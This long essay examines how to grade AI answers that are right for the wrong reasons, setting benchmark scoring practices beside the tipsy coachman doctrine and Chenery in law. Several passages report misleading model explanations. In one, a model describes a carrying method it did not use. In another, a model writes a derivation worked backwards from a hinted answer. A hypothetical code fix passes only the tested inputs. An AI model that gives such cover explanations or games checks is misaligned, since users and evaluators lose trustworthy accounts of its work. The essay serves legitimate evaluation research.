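# Grading AI answers that are right for the wrong reasons: what the tipsy coachman rule supports and where it fails

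## What it means to be right for the wrong reasons

An answer is right for the wrong reasons when it is correct but the method behind it is faulty. For example, crossing out the 6s in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct. The method is invalid because only common factors can be cancelled, and 6 is not a factor of 16 or 64. The fraction equals 1/4 because dividing the top and bottom by 16 gives 1 and 4. *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (Ekhad, 2017) describes the crossing-out as "the right answer by the wrong method". It also recounts a story in which the writer Haim Shapira simplified 64/16 this way in front of his students, and a full minute passed before one of them objected.

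The trick also correctly turns 19/95 into 1/5, 26/65 into 2/5 and 49/98 into 4/8. In *Anomalous Cancellation*, an entry in an online mathematics encyclopedia, Weisstein lists these three and 16/64 as the only proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators for which it works. A pupil who knew nothing about fractions except how to cross out digits would therefore get full marks on a test of those four, provided the examiner accepted 4/8 for 1/2. Given 13/39, the same pupil would answer 1/9 instead of 1/3.

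A little algebra shows how rarely crossing out the shared digit gives the right answer. Write the top number as 10a + b and the bottom number as 10b + c, where b is the shared digit. Crossing out b leaves a/c, which equals the original fraction only when c(9a + b) = 10ab. For 16/64 both sides equal 60, but for 13/39 the left side is 108 and the right side is 30. Of the 360 proper fractions of this form without zeros, four satisfy the equation, so a pupil using this method on all 360 would score just over 1 percent.

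Crossing out digits is a *shortcut*, meaning a cue or rule that gives right answers on the test items but not on the task in general. A correct answer that comes from a guess, a shortcut, a forbidden step or an invalid argument is an *unsound success*. Language models produce unsound successes too, but researchers disagree about how many. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) found flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69 percent of the correct answers from three small models, while *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that correct answers with flawed reasoning were extremely rare in mathematics.

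An examiner who looks only at the 1/4 is doing *outcome-only grading*, which scores just the final answer or end state. In *process-sensitive grading*, how the pupil or model reached the answer can change the mark. A grader's main evidence of how a model reached its answer is the *trace*, the written reasoning and actions that the model produces before it answers. OpenAI's *Trace grading*, the documentation for one commercial tool, describes scoring an AI agent's trace, the log of its decisions, reasoning steps and tool calls (commands by which a model operates other software).

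School examiners mix the two kinds of grading. Pearson Edexcel's *Mark Scheme (Results)* (2024), for an international school mathematics exam, normally gives full marks to a correct answer with no working, but 0 if the working clearly shows that the answer came from an incorrect method. Under AQA's *GCSE Mathematics 8300/2F Foundation Tier Paper 2 Calculator Mark scheme* (2024), examiners give the benefit of the doubt when they only suspect a bad method, and penalise the pupil when there is no doubt. Under either policy, a pupil who writes only 1/4 does better than one who shows the crossed-out sixes, even if both did the same thing, because an examiner can only mark what is on the page. Boards can require working when they care about the method. For one factorising question in its paper, Pearson Edexcel gives 0 out of 4 for a correct answer without working.

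### Three things people call "the reason"

The "reason" for a pupil's answer of 1/4 can mean three things. The written reason is whatever the page shows, such as crossed-out sixes or a division by 16. The actual reason is the process that produced the answer. An available reason is a good justification for the answer, whether or not the pupil thought of it, so division by 16 is an available reason even for the pupil who crossed out digits.

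In everyday life people mostly treat the written reason as the actual one, but this is risky with language models. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines the computation inside one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while a parallel path worked out the last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic separately.

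In that example the model gave its explanation after the answer, so it tells us little about working that a model writes out first. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on what written reasoning can reveal, describes a case where the working came first. Researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem along with a hint that the answer was 4, and the model wrote a derivation of several steps that ended in 4. Analysis of its internals showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because 0.8 would lead to 4. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes written reasoning as faithful when information runs from the question through the reasoning to the answer. When the reasoning is unfaithful, there is a direct path from question to answer, and the reasoning may look plausible without representing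 the computation.

The steps a language model writes out can affect its answer, at least for one small open model doing multi-digit addition. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested versions of the model saved at three successive stages of its later training. The experiment stopped each version from attending to one piece of its own working at a time, then measured how much its predictions for later steps and for the answer shifted. Steps that applied a carry mattered more in the two later versions than in the earliest, while restatements of the problem and formatting mattered little in any of them. Dalton also pasted the working from one version into another, and all three versions did better with working from the final stage.

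A model's written reasoning can also look worse than the computation behind its answer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model works on a right triangle whose short sides are 5 and 12. It wrongly writes that the long side is 16, then a few lines later uses the correct value, 13, without comment and gets the correct perimeter. A careful reader can catch this because the text contradicts itself. But when a coherent explanation hides a shortcut, Barez and colleagues say that only methods with access to the model's internals can detect it.

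### The tipsy coachman and four rules for giving credit

In Florida, an appellate court may uphold a trial court's correct ruling even if the judge gave bad reasons for it, as long as the record contains a valid basis for the ruling. Lawyers call this the tipsy coachman rule, after an Oliver Goldsmith poem in which a carriage gets home even though its coachman is drunk.

The tipsy coachman rule lets a result stand when an available reason supports it, even if the judge's own reason was bad. Courts have worked out the rule's limits case by case. Applying it to AI requires a counterpart to the court record, which consists of the evidence and proceedings before the trial court. In an evaluation, that counterpart can be the material the model was free to use, such as the question and any documents that came with it. With this substitution, the rule becomes one of four policies a grader might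 adopt.

The table applies all four to two cases in which a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4. In one, the model openly crosses out the sixes. In the other, it writes a valid division by 16, but this conceals that it actually got the answer by crossing out the sixes.

| Rule | Credits a correct answer if | Sixes crossed out on the page | Division on the page, digits crossed out in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
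| Answer-only rule | it matches the key | Credit | Credit |
| Record rule | the record contains some adequate support for it, whether or not the model used that support | Credit | Credit |
| Sound-reasons rule | the reasoning the model gave is valid | No credit | Credit |
| Actual-reasons rule | valid reasons also produced it, so that the stated reasons are not a cover | No credit | No credit |

A model that writes the division and really does divide gets credit under every rule. The whole dispute is about unsound successes.

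The answer-only rule and the record rule give the same result for 16/64 only because the question contains everything needed to justify 1/4. They can give different results when the question contains less information. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of mathematics solutions with correct answers and flawed reasoning. In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the task is to find the number of trucks. The flawed solution reaches the correct answer, 20, by invoking an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserting that no other number will do. The record rule gives this solution credit because the question supports 20, but the sound-reasons rule does not. If the statement about twice as many cars were removed and the key still listed 20, only the answer-only rule would give credit, because nothing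 in the question would support that answer. Sun and colleagues made some of their items this way, by removing a premise from the problem.

Read strictly, the sound-reasons rule gives no credit for a bare answer, because there is no reasoning to assess. The exam boards apply a softer version of the rule and presume that the pupil's reasoning was valid.

The rules also differ in what a grader has to know. The answer-only rule requires only an answer key. The record rule requires someone to check the answer against the material, and the sound-reasons rule requires someone to read the trace and judge it. The actual-reasons rule requires looking inside the model, and the method Anthropic described in March 2025 was too laborious to use on a test of thousands of questions. Anthropic reported that understanding what the method found took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of a few dozen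 words, and that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation.

### How a typical benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring procedure that developers use to measure and compare models. Most familiar benchmarks use one of a few scoring methods.

The simplest way to grade a model's answer is to have a program extract it and compare it with an answer key. This method is so standard that Sun and colleagues use it to measure how well models solve problems, even though they study bad reasoning behind good answers. The nine models they tested all scored at least 94.7 percent, but that score counts correct answers, so it would be the same if some of the solutions behind them were unsound.

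Graders usually check programming tasks by running unit tests, small programs that test whether a piece of code behaves as it should. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, describes how this works in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark. The model gets a real problem report from a public software project and writes a fix. The fix passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the tests that used to succeed still do. A fix that handles only the particular inputs in the tests would also pass, even though it would fail on other inputs.

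For agents, meaning models that act over many steps, a benchmark can compare the state of a database at the end with the state it should be in. *τ-bench* (2024) has a model act as a customer service agent for simulated customers. Its score for each task is a product of two numbers, each 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor, r_action, is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and the second is 1 if the agent's replies contain all the information the customer needed. The name r_action is a little misleading, since the factor compares databases, not the actions that changed them. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) call this final-state evaluation in *A Matter of TASTE*, and point out that many sequences of actions count as correct as long as they produce the same final database.

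These procedures are all outcome-only because the scoring program uses only the answer, the code or the database (plus, in *τ-bench*, the replies to the customer). Two runs that match on these items get the same mark, even if the rest of their traces differ.

The scoring program of the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, is a partial exception. *SpeechGym* (2026), which uses the program to train voice agents, lists five yes-or-no checks and says each task uses some of them. One covers whether the agent made the required changes through the right tool calls with the right arguments, which is partly a test of process. But Keren and colleagues report that most tasks leave such action checks out of the main score. *SpeechGym* describes the score as blind to "how the interaction was conducted" even when these checks are included.

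Comparing the final database with the expected one can miss a skipped step. Anthropic sketches a grading scheme for a refund agent that includes checking whether the agent called a tool to verify the customer's identity. Suppose an agent skips the verification and refunds the correct amount to a customer who happens to be genuine. A grader that compares databases passes the agent because the refund is correct, while the check on tool calls fails it.

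Whether the pass is a mistake may depend on what the score is for. Someone checking whether yesterday's refunds were correct needs only the database, but someone deciding whether to let the agent handle tomorrow's refunds, when a caller may be an impostor, has a reason to care about the skipped step. Developers care about both the result and the steps. Anthropic advises that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took, because agents find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. In the same guide, Anthropic says it does not take scores at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts.

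## How courts review right results reached by wrong reasons

Goldsmith wrote *Retaliation*, the comic poem behind the tipsy coachman rule, in 1774, after the actor David Garrick challenged him to a contest in which each would write the other's epitaph. *Tipping the ole tipsy coachman over in his grave* (Muniz, 2007) recounts that Goldsmith wrote Garrick's and then ten more, including his own. The coachman appears in the epitaph of a man whose conduct was right although his arguments were wrong. According to *The "Tipsy Coachman Rule" (in Florida)*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that man was probably William Burke, a Member of Parliament.

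A Georgia judge, Logan Bleckley, introduced the coachman into case law in Lee v. Porter (1879). He observed that appellate courts often affirm a judgment on a theory the lower court had not thought of or had expressly rejected. The human mind, he wrote, often "finds the truth when wholly unable to find the way that leads to it". Muniz points out that Bleckley did not need these observations to decide the case. The losing party had not supplied enough of a record for the court to find an error, which alone was a reason to affirm.

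The Florida Supreme Court adopted Bleckley's passage, including the poem, in Carraway v. Armour (1963). A deputy commissioner had awarded workers' compensation under the wrong provision of a statute, and the state's Industrial Commission had reversed the award. The court reinstated the award because a different provision supported substantially the same conclusion, according to Mondaq's *To Err Is Human, But The Tipsy Coachman Rule Can Get The Trial Judge Home* (2018), a history of the rule written for appellate lawyers.

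Florida courts followed the rule before it had a name. In Chase v. Cowart (1958), the Florida Supreme Court said that an appeal depends on whether the trial judge's conclusion is correct, not on whether the judge "traveled the proper route". The name "tipsy coachman" spread after 1984, when an appellate judge mentioned in a dissent that some lawyers used it, and hundreds of Florida opinions have used it since. Most American courts follow some version of the rule under plainer names, such as "right for any reason".

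### Why a bad reason is not enough to win an appeal

The argument for the rule begins with the appellate court's presumption that the trial court's judgment is correct. The appellant, the losing party who brings the appeal, has to show an error in the result. If any ground in the record supports that result, the appellant has shown only that the judge explained it badly, and the appellate court has nothing to correct.

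Suppose a judge in a car crash lawsuit rules for the defendant, concluding that the plaintiff sued too late. The judge miscounted the days, and the plaintiff sued in time. But the judge also found, after hearing the witnesses, that the defendant did not cause the plaintiff's injuries. The plaintiff would have lost even if the judge had counted correctly, so an appellate court would uphold the judgment.

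In Dade County School Board v. Radio Station WQBA (1999), the Florida Supreme Court extended this reasoning from what judges may consider to what lawyers may argue. The dispute involved a Miami parade that the station ran as a promotion. Nakamura's *Dade County School Board v. Radio Station WQBA* describes an agreement in which the school board promised to cover certain claims against the station. The court reasoned that if appellate judges must affirm any legally correct judgment, whatever the trial judge's reasons, then the appellee, the party who won in the lower court, must be free to point out any ground that supports it, including grounds the appellee never raised at trial.

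Appellants, by contrast, normally have to raise a point at trial before they can use it to seek a reversal, so that the judge has a chance to fix the mistake. Appellate courts in Florida may also affirm on a ground that neither side has argued, even if the appellee files no brief.

It is less clear whether courts have to look for such grounds. *The Butler Tetralogy* (Herb and Kanoff), an article in the Florida Bar's journal, notes that Oregon treats the rule as discretionary. Some Florida appellate opinions also say that a court "may" apply it, but according to the article, the Florida Supreme Court's more recent decisions suggest that courts must.

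### What the record has to contain

The record has to support the new ground, and Florida courts have often held that it did not. The rule is therefore narrower in practice than the phrase "any ground in the record" suggests.

In Robertson v. State (2002), a trial judge admitted testimony that the defendant had once threatened someone else with an AK-47. An appellate court upheld that decision under the Williams rule, Florida's rule on when a jury may hear about a defendant's other crimes. The prosecution had not relied on the Williams rule at trial, and the judge had not considered it. The Florida Supreme Court held that the appellate court had misused the tipsy coachman rule.

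Part of the problem was that the judge had not made the decisions that the Williams rule requires: whether the defendant committed the earlier act, whether it is similar enough to the charged crime to be relevant, whether it happened too long ago, and whether it would prejudice the jury more than it would help them. The defendant also had no warning that the Williams rule was at issue, and so had no reason to offer evidence on these points, which left the record without any evidence the defendant would have offered.

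State Farm v. Levine (2002) involved a similar gap. After a trial, the losing side complained that a juror had failed to disclose something during jury selection, and the trial judge refused to order a new trial. On appeal, the winner argued that the juror's silence was not material, meaning not important enough to matter. The lawyers had argued about this to some extent at trial, but neither they nor the judge had focused on it. The Florida Supreme Court said the record was too limited to decide the point as a matter of law and sent the case back.

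Even a full record may not be enough if the trial judge left a question of fact undecided. In Bueno v. Workman (2009), an appellate court said it could not apply the rule where the trial court had made no factual findings on an issue and an appellate court could not properly make them. Another appellate court followed Bueno in Powell v. State (2013). In the car crash example, suppose the witnesses disagreed about who caused the injuries, and the judge ruled on the filing date alone without deciding whom to believe. The transcript would contain evidence for both the plaintiff's and the defendant's versions, and an appellate court could not choose between them.

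Powell also dealt with an appellee who raises a new ground for the first time at oral argument, when the appellant has only a few minutes of reply time to answer it. The court wrote that the rule does not oblige judges to "blaze new trails that even the tipsiest of coachman could not have traversed". It did not rule out ever considering an argument raised this late, but said that basic due process weighs against it.

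In Butler v. Yusem, a partnership dispute, Butler claimed that Yusem had fraudulently and negligently misled him. The trial judge rejected both claims because Butler had not shown "due diligence", a defence that Yusem had failed to plead. The appellate court affirmed anyway, deciding that by "due diligence" the judge had meant that Butler had not justifiably relied on what Yusem told him.

The Florida Supreme Court disagreed with that reading and told the appellate court to consider each claim separately under the tipsy coachman rule. The appellate court gave the same answer again without doing so, and in 2010 the Supreme Court reversed it a second time. It held that fraudulent misrepresentation does not require justifiable reliance, so the substitute ground was legally wrong for that claim. Negligent misrepresentation does require it, but the trial judge's findings did not show that Butler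 had failed to prove it. The case went back to the trial court. An appellate court that wants to substitute one ground for another must therefore check that the new ground would defeat the claim and that the findings support it.

A procedural rule can prevent an appellate court from affirming on a new ground even when the law and the facts might support it. In Florida, a party who asks for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, has to state the grounds in the motion. In Walls v. Roadway, described in Carlton Fields' *Right for Any Reason*, a trial court granted summary judgment on three claims although the motion and the court's reasoning addressed only one. The appellate court refused to consider new arguments about the other two because accepting them would have let the winner avoid that requirement.

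### When the missing step is a judgment call

All of these limits concern facts or procedure. Caballero-Quinones v. Wilder, decided on April 17, 2026, raised the harder problem of whether an appellate court can supply a decision that the law leaves to the trial judge's discretion. The three judges of Florida's Sixth District Court of Appeal split two to one, and Florida Law Weekly carries their opinions.

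Elisamuel Caballero-Quinones, a mail carrier, was stopped at a red light. A sheriff's deputy on an emergency call, with lights and sirens on, drove through a red light at the same intersection and collided with a truck that had a green light. The collision sent that truck into the mail truck and injured Caballero-Quinones. He sued the sheriff as the deputy's employer. The main question at trial was whether the other driver should have yielded or the deputy should have been more careful.

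The sheriff's office had investigated, and its traffic safety board had concluded that the crash was preventable and that the deputy was at fault. A lieutenant confirmed this under oath as the office's official representative, but the trial judge would not let the jury hear his testimony. The judge ruled that a legal privilege for accident reports protected the investigation, and also indicated that the testimony was evidence of a traffic citation and of a remedial measure taken after the crash, both of which Florida law restricts. The jury found that the deputy had not been negligent.

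On appeal, all three judges agreed that the trial judge's reasons were wrong. The accident report privilege covers crash reports and statements made for them, and the lieutenant's testimony was neither. The plaintiff's lawyer had also promised not to mention the citation or the deputy's punishment.

The sheriff then invoked the tipsy coachman rule. Under section 90.403 of Florida's evidence code (Rule 403), a judge excludes relevant evidence if the danger that it will unfairly prejudice or mislead the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. The sheriff argued that the testimony failed this test, so the trial judge had been right to exclude it, but conceded that the judge had not relied on Rule 403.

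Judge Mize, writing for the majority, refused to apply the test for the first time on appeal. Rule 403 requires a judge to weigh things that have no common scale, and two reasonable judges can reach opposite decisions about the same testimony without either making a legal error. The appellate court could therefore determine whether excluding the testimony would have been permissible, but not whether this trial judge would have excluded it.

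Rule 403 rulings are discretionary, which makes them different from the legal questions to which courts usually apply the tipsy coachman rule. Whether fraudulent misrepresentation requires justifiable reliance, for example, has one correct answer, and an appellate court can work it out for itself. A discretionary question may have two acceptable answers, so even if the trial judge reached one of them, the judge might have chosen the other after reasoning properly.

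Mize added that a trial judge is better placed to do the weighing. The judge has heard the live testimony and seen how the jury reacted to particular witnesses, while appellate judges have only the written record. He noted that the U.S. Supreme Court had taken the same view of the federal Rule 403 in Sprint v. Mendelsohn, a unanimous 2008 decision. The majority ordered a new trial, at which the judge may apply Rule 403 and could exclude the same testimony again.

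Judge Wozniak thought this was pointless. In her partial dissent, she argued that the testimony was irrelevant because the board had asked whether the deputy "could have done something" to avoid the crash, which is not the legal test for negligence. Even if the testimony was relevant, she thought the jury would probably adopt the board's conclusion instead of reaching its own, and she could not see how a judge could properly use discretion to admit it. Both sides had conceded that the facts were fully developed. If the trial judge excluded the testimony again, the second jury would hear the same evidence the first had heard over four days.

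If Wozniak was right that only one answer was possible, the majority's main objection is much weaker, since no one would have to guess what the trial judge would have done. The majority replied that she was wrong about this case because the testimony amounted to the defendant admitting fault, which is strong evidence of negligence, and a reasonable judge could well have allowed it. That reply seems persuasive on the facts. But the majority worded its holding to cover every case in which the trial judge did no weighing under Rule 403, so it appears to rule out affirming even where the answer is obvious.

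Another Florida appellate court, the First District, has ruled the other way. In Childers v. State (2006), a trial judge had excluded evidence about a prosecution witness's plea agreement as irrelevant. The First District held that it was relevant but upheld the exclusion under Rule 403, which the trial judge had not applied. Padovano, one of the judges who supported the result, said that the trial judge would have had to exclude the evidence anyway. Wozniak made the same kind of argument twenty years later.

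Chief Judge Kahn dissented in the later stages of Childers. Normally a trial judge does the weighing and a higher court reviews it for abuse of discretion. Kahn argued that when the appellate court does the weighing itself, no court reviews that weighing under any standard.

Mondaq answers Kahn by arguing that a judge who thought the evidence completely irrelevant would probably not have decided that its value outweighed the risk of prejudice, so the appellate court could make a good guess at the missing decision. This argument works better for Childers than for Caballero-Quinones, because a ruling that evidence is privileged does not show how useful the judge thought it was. However, the sheriff's lawyer did say that irrelevance had been one of the grounds for an earlier ruling in the case.

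The First District seemed to change its mind in 2010, when it said in Webster v. Body Dynamics that the trial judge should do the weighing. But in Mizell v. State (2022) it followed Childers again without discussing Webster. The Sixth District certified that its decision directly conflicts with Childers and Mizell, which asks the Florida Supreme Court to settle the matter. None of the four opinions the court issued on June 25, 2026, the latest in Hall Approved's archive, decided the case. Until the court takes up the question, the answer depends on which district hears the appeal.

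### Whether the rule is fair to the loser

Lawyers who represent appellants have complained about the rule for years. Muniz argues that WQBA "stacked the proverbial deck", because the party that won at trial can search the record for new arguments, while the party that lost must stick to its old ones. He sees no good reason to reward the winner for failing to make an argument on time.

His example is a dispute over a written document. The trial judge admits outside evidence of its meaning over the loser's objection. Such evidence is proper if the document is ambiguous, but the winner never argued that it was, despite several chances. On appeal, the winner can make that argument for the first time, and the appellate court can then find the document ambiguous and affirm. Muniz wanted the Florida Supreme Court to abandon WQBA and the decisions that built on it.

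In Hicks v. State (2019), a dissenting First District judge made a similar complaint, accusing the majority of unfairly raising new issues on its own. The majority replied that raising a new ground for reversal is different from affirming on any basis that the record supports. An appellant has the burden of showing that the court must reverse, and cannot meet it while a good reason to affirm remains.

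That reply is sound if one accepts where the burden lies, but it does not address surprise. A party who had heard the new argument at trial might have called another witness or asked different questions. Robertson reduces this problem, because a court that follows it will not affirm on a ground that the loser had no chance to contest with evidence. When the new ground is purely a question of law, surprise harms the appellant less, because the appellant can answer it in a brief as well as at trial. The complaint is strongest when the court affirms on a ground nobody has briefed, because the appellant may learn of it only from the decision.

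Herb and Kanoff defend the rule on practical grounds, arguing that faulty reasoning does the parties no harm as long as the record supports the result, and that the rule prevents pointless relitigation. The parties must still receive due process, they add. They advise appellants to generally challenge the result rather than the judge's reasoning.

### Why federal agencies have to stand on their own reasons

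American courts treat federal agencies differently. In the leading case, *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation et al* (1943), known as Chenery I, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a court may uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted.

The case concerned Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company that was reorganising under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). While the SEC was considering a series of plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its 159,269 preferred shares for about $328,000. Under the fourth plan, they would have exchanged those shares for stock with a book value of about $1.16 million.

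The SEC found no fraud or concealment, but it still ruled that managers have a duty not to trade in a company's shares while they are reorganising it. It approved a plan that made the managers give up the shares at cost plus 4 percent interest. The SEC said it was applying principles that courts had already established, but the Supreme Court found that those principles did not forbid managers from buying shares merely because they were managers.

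By then the SEC had a better argument. Its lawyers told the Court that managers have unusual power over the timing and course of a reorganisation, and that the agency's long experience justified a strict rule. Justice Frankfurter's majority opinion accepted that these reasons might have entitled the SEC to adopt such a rule. But the SEC had not given them when it made the order, so the Court could not uphold the order on those grounds.

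In the same opinion, Frankfurter restated the opposite rule for courts. An appellate court must affirm a lower court's correct decision even if the lower court "gave a wrong reason". He said it would be wasteful to send a case back just to have the lower court reinstate the same decision, when the appellate court could supply the proper ground itself.

This explanation applies only where the appellate court has the power to supply the ground. Frankfurter gave the example of a decision that depends on a fact only a jury can find. If the jury has not found that fact, an appellate court cannot find it instead. He said similar considerations apply to agencies. Congress had asked the SEC to decide what was fair to investors, and a court that decided this for the SEC would be taking over its job.

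In both Chenery I and Caballero-Quinones, the reviewing judges could see a possible justification for the result but declined to rely on it because someone else had to make the choice. The cases are therefore more alike than their opposite general rules suggest. The difference is partly that this situation arises more often when courts review agencies. Much of what a trial judge decides is law, which an appellate court can decide for itself, whereas agencies often make policy choices that a court has no authority to make.

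Three justices dissented in Chenery I. Justice Black thought the SEC had already made its reasons clear enough and that the Court was making it "use more words". He expected the SEC to comply by changing the form of its decision.

The 1947 sequel partly proved him right. The managers asked the SEC to treat their shares like everybody else's, and it refused again, this time relying on its own reading of the statute and its experience with reorganisations. It explained that managers who are buying shares have the temptation and the opportunity to run the reorganisation so that other investors sell cheaply. Because bad intent would be very hard to prove, the SEC thought it made sense to deny them the profit even if they had acted in good faith. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order, four years after rejecting the first one.

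Justice Murphy, who had dissented in 1943, wrote the new majority opinion. Justice Jackson dissented, joined by Frankfurter, the author of the 1943 majority opinion. Jackson protested that the order, the evidence and the legislation were the same as before. He mocked the majority for deferring to the SEC's "accumulated experience in solving a problem with which it had never before been confronted".

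The first decision changed what the courts could review, even though the managers ended up where they had started. That outcome makes the decision look like the waste Frankfurter wanted to avoid. But in 1943 the SEC had claimed to be following existing law, and the Court could check that claim and find it false. By 1947 the SEC had taken responsibility for a policy of its own and explained why the policy fitted the statute.

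Courts regularly uphold acts of Congress for reasons Congress never gave, and they uphold lower courts' judgments despite bad reasons, so the stricter Chenery rule for agencies needs its own explanation. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) traces the rule to the constitutional limits on how Congress may delegate its power. Stack argues that a delegation is valid only if it requires the agency to state its grounds for using the power. He does not think distrust of the lawyers who defend agencies in court is enough to explain the rule.

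Stack identifies two practical benefits. Politically accountable officials have to adopt the reasons for a decision themselves, instead of leaving their lawyers to supply them later. Giving reasons also makes decisions more regular and rational. Neither benefit depends on whether the agency got the result right, which explains why a court might send back an order it suspects is sensible.

### Reasons that are not the real ones

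Chenery requires an agency to state adequate reasons, but an agency could state adequate reasons that had nothing to do with its decision. The Supreme Court faced this problem in Department of Commerce v. New York (2019). The Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

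Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the Court, held that the evidence before Ross could support a decision to ask the question. But the evidence also showed that Ross had wanted the question from early in his tenure, and that the Justice Department requested it only after his department had gone looking for another agency to do so. The Court concluded that the voting rights explanation was contrived and sent the matter back, and the government carried out the census without the question.

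This demand is stricter than the one in Chenery and resembles the actual-reasons rule for crediting answers. Courts rarely make it. They normally accept the explanation an agency gives, and they inquire further only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. An official can also have unstated motives besides the stated one without losing the case. Justice Thomas objected in dissent that the Court had never struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.

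### When sending a case back is pointless

Courts can also avoid waste by affirming a judgment despite a harmless error, which is a wrong ruling that did not affect the outcome. Under the tipsy coachman rule, by contrast, they affirm because the challenged ruling was correct for another reason. In Webster, the First District would not use Rule 403 to justify excluding the evidence, but it affirmed the judgment because the error was harmless.

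Applying this idea to agencies creates a tension with Chenery. The federal statute on judicial review requires courts to take account of whether an agency's error was prejudicial, while Chenery bars them from upholding an order on reasoning of their own. The Supreme Court considered this tension in FDA v. Wages and White Lion (2025). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told manufacturers of certain flavoured e-cigarette products that their marketing plans would be critical to their applications for authorisation, then refused the applications without evaluating the plans. The FDA argued that this made no difference, because similar plans had not been good enough in other cases.

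The Fifth Circuit, a federal appellate court, had rejected that argument because it believed it could excuse an agency's error only in very narrow circumstances. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the Fifth Circuit had read an earlier decision too broadly, and told it to reconsider the question. The Court explained that sending a case back would be pointless if an agency had made many factual findings supporting its decision and only one was unsound, because it would be clear that the error did not affect the result. The Court did not decide whether the FDA's failure to evaluate the marketing plans was that kind of error.

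## The case for grading the answer alone

In Chenery I, Frankfurter thought it wasteful to send a case back just so that a lower court could reach the same decision for better reasons. Likewise, a better argument would not make a model's right answer any more correct. Supporters of grading the answer alone can say that they treat models as appellate courts treat lower-court judges.

Grading the answer alone goes further than the tipsy coachman rule does. A Florida court that applies the rule has to find a ground for the decision in the record, but a program that compares an answer with a key gives credit even when nothing in the question supports the answer.

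Supporters can reasonably reply that an appellate court has no answer key, so it can only show that a result is right by finding a ground for it. In an evaluation, the person who wrote the key has already done that work. This reply fails when the key is wrong or the question does not support the key's answer. Also, a court that affirms a judgment settles one dispute without certifying the judge, whereas people often read a benchmark score as evidence of how a model will do on other questions.

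The case for the answer-only rule therefore has to rest mainly on arguments about evaluation itself.

### The user receives the answer

Anthropic explains what an outcome is with the example of an agent asked to book a flight. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The traveller needs that reservation, so an agent that makes it after several blunders has helped more than one that produces a flawless transcript but no reservation.

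*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, follows this approach. In all 507 cases, a program compares the final database with the correct one, and the agent may take any steps to get there. In 30 cases, the grader must also check the agent's final message, for example to make sure that it does not reveal a hotel's confidential classification, since revealing it would not change the database.

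What a customer should receive along the way is harder to treat as part of the outcome than what they receive at the end. In a banking task from *CXBench* (2026), a customer wants to dispute a transaction. The outcome checker looks at whether the agent filed a dispute with the right details, but not at whether it first gave the customer the required disclosures. An agent can file the dispute correctly without giving them, so *CXBench* gives a separate verdict on the process.

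In mathematics, the explanation can be all the user needs. A parent who asks how many toy trucks a child has can use the number 20, but a mathematician who asks whether a theorem is true usually wants a proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls it incongruous to test mathematical reasoning by the final value alone, given that mathematicians have valued proof over assertion since Euclid.

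The argument for grading the answer alone works only where someone can use the answer without relying on the explanation. This is less common in practice than in an evaluation, because a user usually doesn't have the grader's answer key and may have only the explanation to judge the answer by.

### An answer key is cheap and leaves little to taste

FrontierMath, a set of 338 very hard mathematics problems, shows how little work marking can take. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The model submits a short program that returns its answer and may run for at most 30 seconds. The model gets 1 point if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to decide whether an argument is complete enough to deserve the point. In announcing another set of problems, Epoch AI notes that checking written proofs is extremely labour-intensive.

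A simple program may fail to recognise a correct answer written in a different form from the answer key, but a language model can do the comparison instead. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract short answers and compare them with the key, and the model's marks were nearly identical to human graders' marks.

But an answer key that is easy to use may still be hard to get right. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12. Together, these 147 problems made up 42 percent of the original set. Scores then rose across the board, according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm. One would expect a rise, since a correct answer gets no credit when the key is wrong.

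An answer key can also be too strict. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing research results. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95 percent after Anthropic fixed these faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup.

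Grading reasoning is getting cheaper. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) had models grade 1,000 proofs that human experts had already graded. The best cheap models agreed with the experts on pass-or-fail decisions about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. Models can also write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, although someone still has to translate the problem into Lean correctly.

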